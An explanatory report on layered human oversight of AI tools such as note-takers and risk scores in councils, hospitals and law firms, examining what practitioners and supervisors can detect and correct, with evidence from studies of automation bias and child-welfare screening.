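# Layered human oversight of AI in service organisations: what practitioners, supervisors, organisations and regulators can each see and correct

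## What oversight of AI in a service organisation consists of

Service organisations, such as councils, hospitals, law firms, benefits agencies and insurers, deal with people one case at a time. A worker meets someone or reads their file, then records what they need or may claim, and a decision follows. Many of these organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) somewhere between the meeting and the decision. Human oversight means monitoring what an AI system produces, or the effects it has, with the power to correct, override or stop it. The social worker who reads a draft, the manager who reads a few drafts, the director who bought the software and the inspector who visits from outside usually share this work, with different information and powers.

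### Where the AI comes in

Drafting records is probably the most visible use. An AI note-taker records and transcribes a conversation, then drafts a summary or an assessment, which the worker edits and signs. Meers, Leishman and colleagues report in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026) that dozens of English local authorities are piloting these tools in social care. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank that studies AI and society, counted 85 authorities using them, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a charity's summary of the research. The tools are appealing because text-based work takes up at least 68 per cent of social workers' time, according to an estimate cited by Meers and colleagues. American hospitals are adopting the same kind of software. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare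 Tools* (2026) mentions a study of five hospitals in which the heaviest users saved more than half an hour a day.

Risk scoring is an older use of AI. A model takes in data about a person and returns a number or a band showing, for example, how likely a defendant is to reoffend, a head scan is to show a bleed, or a child is to come to harm. The foreword to WWCSC's *Ethics of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care* (2020) already described such methods as growing very rapidly in some places. It partly agreed with both those who hoped to find patterns in complicated family histories and those who feared for social workers' professional judgement.

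Selecting cases means deciding which benefit claims an agency investigates, which referrals a team opens first, or which documents a lawyer reads. A mistake can affect someone whose file no worker ever opens. AI is closest to the decision when it sets entitlements, because it turns the answers in an assessment into a level of care, a budget or a payment. A worker who disagrees with the result may not be able to change it.

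These uses overlap. Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust* says "transcription" may already be a misnomer, because many of the products also write reports or support decisions. A council may therefore not realise that a tool it bought for transcription can also influence decisions.

### The four layers

A layer here is a group of people with its own information and its own powers over the AI. Practitioners use the AI's output in a particular person's case. Supervisors review, guide and answer for the work of several practitioners. Organisational governance includes the boards, senior managers, and risk, data and audit staff who buy, configure, monitor and withdraw systems. Regulators are outside the organisation. The layers look roughly like this, with English bodies as the example.

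| Layer | Council social care | Hospital | Law firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | Social workers | Doctors, nurses | Solicitors, paralegals |
| Supervisors | Team managers, practice supervisors | Consultants, ward managers | Supervising partners |
| Organisational governance | Directors, elected members, data protection and audit staff | Board, clinical safety officer, digital and audit staff | Managing partners, compliance and risk officers |
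| Professional regulators | Social Work England | General Medical Council, Nursing and Midwifery Council | Solicitors Regulation Authority |
| State regulators | Care Quality Commission, Ofsted, data protection authority | Care Quality Commission, data protection authority | Data protection authority |

The last two rows form one layer with two kinds of regulator. A professional regulator sets standards for individuals and can restrict or remove their right to practise, while a state regulator enforces law against organisations or products. The two kinds can overlap. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, for example, regulates firms as well as individual solicitors. The courts and ombudsmen belong with the state regulators. Ombudsmen investigate complaints about public bodies and can usually recommend remedies but not order them.

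*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of layered oversight in a hospital that uses an AI tool to analyse head scans for bleeding. A radiologist spots a false result and overrides it for that patient. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the model's performance. A governance committee may restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend the tool and report the problem to the vendor.

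Gaube and colleagues sort oversight by type rather than by who does it. Real-time oversight changes single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight changes the system, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. One person can take part in more than one type. For example, a radiologist who overrides an output can also report a run of bad ones. Their scheme treats wider legal provisions as a surrounding influence. Regulators oversee AI in a looser sense than practitioners, supervisors and organisations do, since few regulators watch a system while it runs.

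The provider, the company that supplies the system, is outside the four layers but may hold information that none of them has. Abridge, which makes note-taking software for American health care, said in a statement published by HealthDay that it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments once a model is in use.

In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein objects that research and policy treat human oversight as one generic thing. He distinguishes three forms, in which the overseer is the final decision-maker, the system operator or an input to a supply chain. These arrangements give people different amounts of agency and distribute blame differently. A social worker who signs an assessment most resembles the final decision-maker. The objection is a good reason to ask what powers people have at each layer, and to distrust any general claim that "a human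 is in the loop".

### Oversight, accountability and liability

A social worker who deletes a false sentence from a draft is exercising oversight. If she misses it and later has to explain to her manager how it got into the record, she is giving an account. Exercising oversight and giving an account often involve the same people, which is perhaps why the two get confused.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) gives the standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a superior, or a body, such as a court or an audit office. Publishing information does not meet the definition, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting the public does not meet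 it either, because the public contributes before a decision is made, while a forum judges the actor's conduct afterwards. Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" partly to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective in getting people redress.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control, by which he means having power over something, including through orders, incentives and rules made in advance. Oversight of AI is mostly control in this sense. An organisation can have a lot of control with little accountability, or the reverse. For example, a practitioner may be accountable for every word of an AI draft but lack the time to check it. A data team may be able to switch a model off without having to explain why it left the model on.

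Accountability can also improve or weaken oversight. People who expect to justify their decisions may pay closer attention. But Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand because they can't explain their doubts well enough.

Legal liability is narrower. It is exposure, under the law, to paying compensation or suffering a penalty. It overlaps with accountability because courts, which judge by detailed legal standards, are one of Bovens's forums, but either can exist without the other. A manager may question a social worker about a careless note that broke no law, and a council may be liable as a corporate body although no individual has explained anything. Bovens notes that holding the organisation liable spares a court from working out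 which official did what. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* relays the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning of "professional or legal repercussions" for errors in AI-generated notes. These repercussions are separate, since a hearing about someone's fitness to practise can go ahead without a lawsuit.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions a person must meet to reduce it reliably.

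The person overseeing an AI system needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power they need depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it might be enough to disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that nobody takes into account, does not count. The person also needs epistemic access, meaning sufficient but not necessarily perfect knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do.

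Self-control, the third condition, is the ability to settle on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The last condition is fitting intentions, because someone with the power and knowledge to reduce a risk may not want to. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who is supposed to guard against unfair recommendations but whose job is to invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict. A social worker who checks AI drafts while trying to clear a caseload faces much the same conflict.

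On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. They warn against reading this as a legal test. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, with "effective" meaning effective enough for the context, but leave open how much is enough. This leaves a gap for anyone writing a policy, though it is hard to see how a general definition could have filled it.

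*Don't blame me* (2026) offers some experimental support for the link between power and knowledge. Participants oversaw a system in which a drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker connection between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. The result concerns people's feelings in a task very different from a care assessment, so it is limited evidence about social work. It does suggest that people are likely to feel less in charge when an organisation takes away their options.

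Causal power and epistemic access depend heavily on a person's position. A practitioner has been in the room with the client and can rewrite the draft, whereas a director has not but can cancel the contract. The two conditions can therefore be assessed by asking what each layer can see and what it can correct. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish monitoring, which meets the need for knowledge, from intervention, which meets the need for power. Their breakdown shows that monitoring can fail because information is missing, unnoticed or misread. Intervention can fail because nobody has the authority, skill and willingness to act, or because it isn't possible in the time available without too much expense or disruption.

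The two questions leave out self-control and intentions, which matter just as much but vary more with workload, job design and incentives than with rank. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects self-control with a stimulating task and autonomy, and suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make appropriate intentions more likely. Managers control most of these conditions for front-line staff. If a social worker struggles to concentrate on her tenth draft of the week, another layer of oversight can partly see and correct the problem.

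Meeting the conditions does not prove that oversight works. Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. They describe three ways of achieving this, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, they identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they intervene on bad outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that person and AI together do better than either would alone. Only synergy fully accounts for the harm overseers do when they change outputs that were right.

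Testing whether oversight works is expensive, and it is easier for an organisation to record that it has instructed the overseer. On the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast, Johann Laux, a researcher there, described a hypothetical employer who gives the overseer two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box marked "instructed". To find out whether the instructions worked, the employer would have to test the overseer afterwards. European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI, but critics such as Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, doubt that people can do what such rules require. Recording that an overseer was instructed does not fulfil the law's purpose or resolve the critics' doubts.

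### Errors in one case and errors across many

What a layer of oversight needs to see depends on the kind of error. A single-case error is one that somebody can recognise by comparing one output with the facts of that case. CARE mentions reports of erroneous warnings of suicidal thoughts in official care records. If a draft attributes such thoughts to a client who expressed none, the social worker who held the conversation can spot the error. Yet these warnings got into the records, so people evidently do not always catch errors they are able to recognise. One likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking or to miss what it leaves out. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reader has to remember what the draft left out.

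A pattern error shows only when someone compares many cases. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* describes research led by Sam Rickman, which found that AI summaries of case notes used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. Similar needs in women were more likely to be omitted or described in milder terms. A worker who reads that an elderly woman "manages with some help" might think the summary is fair, because they have no summary of a man with the same needs to compare it with. LSE says it is unclear which models councils are using, so the finding demonstrates a risk but does not establish that any particular council's tool is biased.

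The distinction concerns how people can detect a fault and is little guide to its cause. The same model may produce both kinds of fault, and a single-case error that keeps recurring also forms a pattern, which anyone able to count the cases can detect.

The following figures illustrate the two kinds of error, but they are invented and imply nothing about real error rates. Suppose a council employs 100 social workers and 10 supervisors, who each supervise ten social workers. An AI note-taker drafts 1,000 assessments a month, half about women and half about men. Thirty of the drafts contain a consequential error, meaning one that could change the care somebody receives or how staff treat them. Social workers catch 21 of these errors, and the other nine enter the record.

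On these figures, the social workers catch 70 per cent of the consequential errors and cut the share of faulty assessments from 3 per cent to 0.9 per cent, so their oversight does some good by the standard of reduced harm. It still leaves nine people a month with a wrong record, or 108 a year at the same rate. Each social worker sees little of the problem, because she handles only ten drafts a month and meets a consequential error about once every three months on average. If the note-taker also described women's needs slightly too mildly in all 500 assessments of women, that fault would not be among the thirty consequential errors. A social worker with five women and five men on her list that month would have almost no chance of noticing it.

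## What front-line practitioners can see and correct

Relying on practitioners to catch AI's errors assumes four things: they know facts the system lacks, they notice when its output is wrong, they have the time and authority to change it, and they do change it. A practitioner corrects an error only if all four hold for that error, so small failure rates compound. If each assumption held for 90 per cent of the errors that met the earlier ones, practitioners would correct 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent, of errors. The social workers in the previous section's invented council caught 21 of 30 consequential errors. Even that 70 per cent rate requires each assumption to hold about 91.5 per cent of the time.

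Good field studies have examined what practitioners know, and many experiments have tested whether they notice errors. Much less research has measured how often they correct the AI drafts that now go into care records.

### Knowing what the system lacks

Some of the best evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. They know what the caller said, and they can look up the family's history among hundreds of data items in county records. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that turns those records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the model scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the case was labelled "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

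A software fault then made some database queries return zeros instead of the real values, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. This created an experiment that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done in 11,802 referrals. Many of the discrepancies were small. Workers investigated 66 per cent of the cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake.

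Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. The visits supported their judgement, as investigators opened a case for more than half of the under-scored families they visited, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that band. Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. 57 per cent is still a majority, although some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons the score didn't cover.

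The workers had two advantages that not every practitioner has. They could still open the original records, which held the correct values, and they had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start after a tool is introduced would perform as well, but their data can't answer this. They also think workers might have detected the fault itself if the tool had displayed its inputs. That implies the workers had been correcting the fault's effects, one family at a time, without knowing about the fault.

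Practitioners' knowledge may also counter bias. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that Allegheny's workers had reduced the racial disparity the tool alone would have produced. The county then supplied different data and advised preparing it differently, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the whole analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the revised figures for cases where workers had discretion.

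| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

These figures are usually, and fairly, read as showing that workers cut the disparity by more than half. But the top row shows that the gap was about the same before workers had the tool, so they seem to have kept the tool from making things worse rather than made them much better. Stapleton and colleagues are wary of such before-and-after comparisons, because other things may have changed. The bottom row also describes a policy that the county never adopted, investigating the 58 per cent of children whom the tool rated high risk. Some of the 17.9 points may reflect that more aggressive policy. Still, the disparity was also smaller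 in relative terms with workers involved. Black children would have been 1.36 times as likely as white children to be investigated under the tool alone, and were 1.16 times as likely when workers used it.

The new data reversed one result. In the original analysis, the tool on its own was more accurate than the workers who used it, by 51.0 per cent to 46.5. In the revised version, the workers were slightly more accurate, by 50.4 per cent to 48.4, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analyses can show which is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it judges workers by how well they predict the outcomes the tool was built to predict, while the workers were trying to do something else.

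The strongest later evidence is a randomised trial in another American county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child protection teams a similar score for some reported families but not others, in a sample of 4,681. Teams could ignore the score, but they looked at it in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where they had it. Hospital admissions for injury were 21 per cent lower among children whose cases came with a score, although teams investigated no more families overall. The teams' notes suggest why. Because the score already summarised a family's history, teams talked more about what it left out, such as recent changes at home.

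Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have, both for children's safety and for equity. This comparison is simulated because legal and practical constraints ruled out a trial in which the algorithm decided. Disparities in harm roughly halved, but the change was not statistically significant, and only 4 per cent of the sample were Black children. The tool's developer also leads the research programme to which the trial belongs. The main caveat here is that about five people, at least one of them a supervisor, met to make each decision, whereas a social worker working alone on a draft has no such help. Equity improved more when the team was larger.

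### Noticing that the output is wrong

A practitioner can know a fact and still not notice that a draft contradicts it. The main reason to expect this is automation bias, which can affect diligent people too. The output often arrives before the practitioner has formed a view, so it becomes her starting point and influences which options she considers. Checking takes effort, and most checks find nothing because the system is usually right, so she looks for less contrary evidence or gives less weight to the evidence she has. When the system is wrong, she may act on its output (an error of commission) or fail to act because it raised no alarm (an error of omission).

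Expertise doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance on AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the EU institutions' data protection authority (EDPS), describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, however, participants who reported more professional experience relied less on the AI. This protects them from its mistakes but may also lead them to ignore good advice. People who relied on the AI more also tended to be more confident in their decisions, so an organisation can't identify over-reliant staff by asking who feels unsure.

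The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is also well documented. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake may reject its advice even when it remains more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where someone could in principle find out the right answer, and aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Service organisations ask for both kinds of work. In a single assessment, a practitioner may have to record whether a client mentioned a fall and predict whether she will fall again, and might trust the AI too much on the first task and too little on the second.

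#### An experiment with fair and unfair advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers against the clock, which stood in for doing a job, and were given money to keep or share with a lender, which stood in for repaying a loan. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do.

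They then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals as deciders. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. One group decided alone. A second got advice from a "fair" AI that took no account of gender or nationality. A third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers showed deciders the AI's preferences and told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

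Deciders followed advice from the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, and deciders' own preferences still influenced their choices with either AI.

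Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because deciders didn't follow the AI much. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by following it. I think the combination is more worrying than plain deference.

A person who overrules the AI nearly half the time probably feels independent of it. The discrimination is visible only across many decisions, because no single choice of a man over a woman looks like a mistake.

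The setting was artificial, since the "job" was adding up sums, but the incentives will be familiar to anyone who works for an employer. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw themselves as representing the company and weren't inclined to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

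Feedback of that kind requires an agreed right answer, and there may not be one for a question such as whom it is fair to interview. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether the person overseeing a hiring system must accept the provider's interpretation of fairness, and points out that if the standard can shift, it is very hard to prove that automation bias affected a decision. A social worker can say for certain that a client never mentioned self-harm, but she will be much less sure that "moderate needs" should have read "high needs".

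#### Whether reliance grows with use

Most experiments last an hour or so, while a council may use an AI note-taker for years. Evidence on longer use is thinner and mostly concerns trust. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reviews some of it. In a field study by Kahr and colleagues, logistics professionals came to trust an AI more over time even though they recognised its imperfections. In repeated legal tasks, trust rose and fell with the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and the timing of its errors. Growing reliance is therefore a reasonable worry but not inevitable, and an early, visible mistake might do a lot to prevent it.

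According to the same review, such studies provide little evidence about whether people keep the ability to judge without the AI. This matters because, although the call workers in Allegheny had that ability before they began using the tool, a newly qualified social worker who has always edited AI drafts may never acquire it.

### Having the time and authority to change it

The best-known example of rushed review comes from the American insurer Cigna. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of about 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged claims where the treatment didn't match the insurer's list for the diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the software was simple sorting technology rather than AI, and that the reviews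 took place after treatment and so denied nobody care.

Patients sued in California later in 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. Since January 2025, California law has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and to consider the patient's own circumstances, which seems hard to do in 1.2 seconds.

Few practitioners work at that speed, but smaller pressures matter too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure increased the AI's influence on people's final judgements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. An organisation can therefore weaken oversight without changing its rules,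 for instance by letting workers approve a draft with one click but making them fill in three boxes to amend it.

Workers' formal authority to override an algorithm can differ from the authority they use in practice. Call workers in Allegheny needed a supervisor's approval to override the strongest recommendation, but they still left 34 per cent of the families it applied to uninvestigated, so requiring approval needn't stop people from disagreeing. EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that used an algorithm called HART to help decide whether to charge suspects or send them on a rehabilitation programme. Officers had full authority over the decision but frequently followed the algorithm.

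EDPS suggests that people may defer in this way because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves to have been right. Accepting the system's output looks like normal procedure, so an override stands out as the worker's own decision. How managers treat the first worker whose override turns out badly can reduce or increase that fear. Managers can also remove the power to override altogether, as the Australian government did with its algorithm for assessing older people's care needs.

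### Correcting the record in practice

The Ada Lovelace Institute's report on AI note-takers, *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), is the most direct evidence about how social workers handle AI drafts. According to a commentary by the British organisation CASCAIDr (2026), the researchers worked across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and held interviews between spring and autumn 2025. Accounts differ on who the 39 interviewees were. CASCAIDr and Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* include managers among them, while Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* counts 39 social workers and mentions senior staff separately. This affects how far the findings describe practitioners' habits rather than managers' beliefs about them.

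The social workers were enthusiastic, and many said the tools saved them time. They also took full responsibility for what the tools produced. But the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* relays that they varied significantly in how reliable and accurate they thought the tools were, and in what they understood being the "human in the loop" to involve. One social worker might compare a draft with her own notes line by line, while a colleague who thinks the tool is dependable skims it for anything odd, and both would sincerely say they had checked it.

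Some errors got through. The report, as quoted by CARE, warns of "harmful inaccuracies being incorporated into official documents", and the false warnings of suicidal thoughts mentioned earlier are the most alarming examples. Deleting such a warning takes a few seconds, so if one reaches the official record, most likely nobody read that part of the draft carefully.

Interviews with 39 people can't establish how common this is or, more usefully, what proportion of invented statements social workers remove before signing. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the Institute, Parker (2026) argues that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but that unreviewed outputs could have serious consequences. Reviewing them uses up some of the time saved. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool saves 40 minutes on an assessment and a proper check takes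 25. The real saving is 15 minutes, and a manager who has planned for 40 has in effect told staff to skip the check. Government Transformation reports that financial pressures and staff shortages were among the reasons for the roll-out, so there is a real risk that managers will plan this way.

Practitioners can catch errors in AI summaries by reading them before they affect someone's care. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people, including policymakers and practitioners, about AI in British public services, with a focus on children with special educational needs and disabilities. One participant described a social worker who had used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment. When she read the summary, it "called out something completely different". The participant said that if the social worker had not read it, the person being assessed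 might not have received the right care plan.

The story is weak evidence because it is second-hand and lacks detail, but it is a useful contrast to the false warnings of suicidal thoughts. In both cases the AI misrepresented something the social worker was in a position to know, and the outcome seems to have depended on whether she read the text. In this case she presumably corrected the summary and carried on, leaving little record of the error. Lyu and colleagues heard that councils rarely discuss error rates, rework or near misses when they assess AI, so catches like hers may never be counted. Organisations will misjudge how well practitioners catch errors if they see only the errors that got through or hear only about the ones that were caught.

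Lyu and colleagues also heard that council staff were using ChatGPT "secretly", and that some were putting sensitive case notes into it. One participant said the council had over a thousand ChatGPT users a month. Another described a policy on responsible AI use that was full of jargon and "buried somewhere". Besides the privacy risk, secret use means nobody else knows there is an AI draft to check, so the practitioner is the only layer of oversight and has had no training for that role.

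Even practitioners who reread a text may not be checking it against anything. In an experiment with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found that users who relied on it too heavily often referred back to its answers during the task. Rereading an AI draft for sense is a similar habit, and the draft will usually pass because these systems are good at writing fluently. To find an invented sentence, the reader needs something independent of the draft, such as her own notes or a good memory of a recent conversation.

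### Which errors practitioners catch and which they miss

Practitioners are best at correcting specific false statements in a draft about things they saw or heard themselves, provided they read the draft soon afterwards and can change it easily. They can also recognise a score that is badly out of line with a family's history, as the Allegheny workers did, if they have independent access to that history. No other layer is likely to do better with errors like these. For example, a supervisor who reads the same draft a week later cannot know what the client said.

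Delay makes omissions especially hard to catch. A worker who writes up four visits on a Friday may remember that something is missing from a draft but not what it was. Plausible errors of degree are also hard to catch. "Some difficulty with stairs" may be a poor description of a woman who hasn't been upstairs since March, but it isn't false, and a tired reader will probably let it stand. The Allegheny results suggest that workers may also be slower to question a score that is too high than one that is too low. That could be sensible where the danger is a missed case of abuse, but it still burdens families who are investigated unnecessarily.

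A practitioner can't detect or correct some faults. She can't correct a decision about somebody whose case the AI never selected, detect a pattern error such as the one LSE researchers found in descriptions of women's needs, or compare her judgement with the one she would have reached without the AI. The Joint Research Centre could detect the AI's effect on judgement only because it had 460 deciders working without AI. An ordinary team where everybody uses the same tool has no such group, and a gradual shift in everyone's judgement would look to each of them like good professional practice.

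## What supervisors can see and correct

A supervisor has a better chance than her team of noticing that everyone's judgement has shifted, because she reads and discusses work by several practitioners. But she did not hear their conversations with clients, and she reads about them in text that both an AI tool and a practitioner have already worked on.

### What supervision is for

In social work, a supervisor and a practitioner typically meet in private every few weeks to go through the practitioner's cases. They discuss what the practitioner saw, what it might mean and what she should do next. The supervisor approves decisions that the practitioner can't take alone and judges whether she can manage another case. These conversations also help a new social worker learn when a bruise or a missed appointment matters.

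Medicine and law combine the same jobs in different proportions. A consultant hears a junior doctor present a case, may also examine the patient, and lets the junior do more alone as his skill grows. A supervising partner in a law firm shares out work and reads drafts before they go to a client or a court. Both can check what they are told against the source, because the patient is still on the ward and anyone can look up a case that a draft cites. Looking up the cases would have exposed the fictitious citations behind England's Ayinde judgment of 2025. A social work supervisor usually has no such way to check a written account of what a client said during a home visit.

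Supervision overlaps with line management, which covers leave, pay, conduct and performance, and the same person often does both. American rules for lawyers distinguish managerial authority in a law firm from direct supervisory authority over a particular lawyer (*Do You Have a Minute?*, Washington State Bar News, 2026). Smith (2025), writing for a local bar association, notes that the supervisory duty applies even to people with no management role. The difference matters for AI because a line manager may know that a social worker closes her cases on time but not have read any of them.

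A supervisor usually starts from the practitioner's account and checks whether it is coherent, whereas someone giving a second opinion examines the case directly and isn't responsible for the first professional's work. Checking for coherence is a good test of an inexperienced worker's reasoning but a weak test of an AI draft, because AI drafts are nearly always coherent.

If workers need approval only to depart from an AI tool's advice, supervisors will also miss the cases where workers wrongly follow it. Allegheny's call workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject the "mandatory" label, but not to accept it. When the software fault gave the label to the wrong families, this safeguard therefore applied only if a worker already doubted that the family needed a visit.

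### What reaches the supervisor

*What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* is a webinar run by CELCIS, a children's care centre at the University of Strathclyde. In it, Stephen Morgan, who directs social work for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, described how one council uses Magic Notes, a commercial AI note-taker. A worker uses it to record a meeting, and it drafts a note from a template. The worker then has to edit the note and copy it into the council's case system. First-line managers provide an extra layer of quality assurance.

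A manager who opens the case system therefore sees only the final version of the record. Suppose it includes the sentence "Mrs Khan said she had stopped taking her tablets". The sentence looks the same whether Mrs Khan said it, the tool invented it or the worker misremembered it. The manager may notice that it contradicts an earlier assessment, or that the care plan doesn't fit the needs described, but she has nothing else to check it against.

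Morgan said managers check that records are personal to the child or family and don't look as though AI produced them. This guards against bland, interchangeable files, which matters because people may ask to read their own records as adults. But the check is largely on style, and an invented detail can make a record look more personal. The check may also encourage staff to remove the stock phrases that would have shown managers which passages came from the tool.

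Supervisors also cannot see from the finished record which errors practitioners have caught. At the same webinar, Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, described a social worker whose AI draft mentioned suicidal thoughts that nobody had discussed. The social worker removed the passage before the record reached the council's system. This may be one of the cases that CARE described as errors in official care records. If so, the practitioner's check worked better than CARE's account suggests. A supervisor reading the corrected version would not have known about the error and could not have warned the rest of the team.

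Access to earlier versions changes what a supervisor can check.

| What she can open | What she can check | What can mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Finished record only | Gaps, contradictions, a plan that doesn't fit the needs | Fluent false statements |
| Recording or transcript | Whether anyone said a particular thing | Poor sound, missing gestures and context |
| The AI's first draft | What the practitioner changed or left alone | Errors that the draft and the record share |
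| Edit history | Whether and when the practitioner changed the text | Edits made in a different system |

A transcript is most useful for checking a single doubtful sentence. According to Morgan, Magic Notes can extract what a particular person said about a subject, in that person's words. A supervisor with access could use this to find the passage about Mrs Khan's tablets in a minute or two, but she should then read the transcript itself, because the extract is also AI output.

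Transcripts can be incomplete too. Bruff's interviewees had poor results in hospitals and with large families who shouted over one another. When clients did not want to be recorded, some social workers dictated their notes in the car afterwards, so the transcript contained only the worker's recollection. Haider, Ferguson and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice*, consulted seven social workers and a project manager for a review commissioned by England's social work regulator. The group's main concern was that AI cannot detect "something not said", meaning body language and context.

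The transcript may also be gone. Dumfries and Galloway has its provider delete transcripts after at most 90 days, and can ask for deletion as soon as staff have finished the record. There are good privacy reasons for this. But 90 days is slightly less than a quarter, so a supervisor who audits files quarterly may find the oldest transcripts missing, and one who investigates a complaint six months later will find none.

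### What she can see across a team

Suppose three social workers each sign a record containing the phrase "initially guarded but engaged well with prompting". Each may think it fairly describes a quiet client. A supervisor who reads all three records has a reason to ask whether the clients were so alike, and whether the phrase came from the AI tool.

A supervisor has reason to distrust what practitioners say about their own drafts. None of Bruff's interviewees reported AI errors getting into their own records, but some worried about apparent errors in their colleagues' records. Some interviewees were probably wrong about their own records, although it is possible that only careful people volunteered. A supervisor may therefore learn more by asking staff what they notice in cases they take over from each other.

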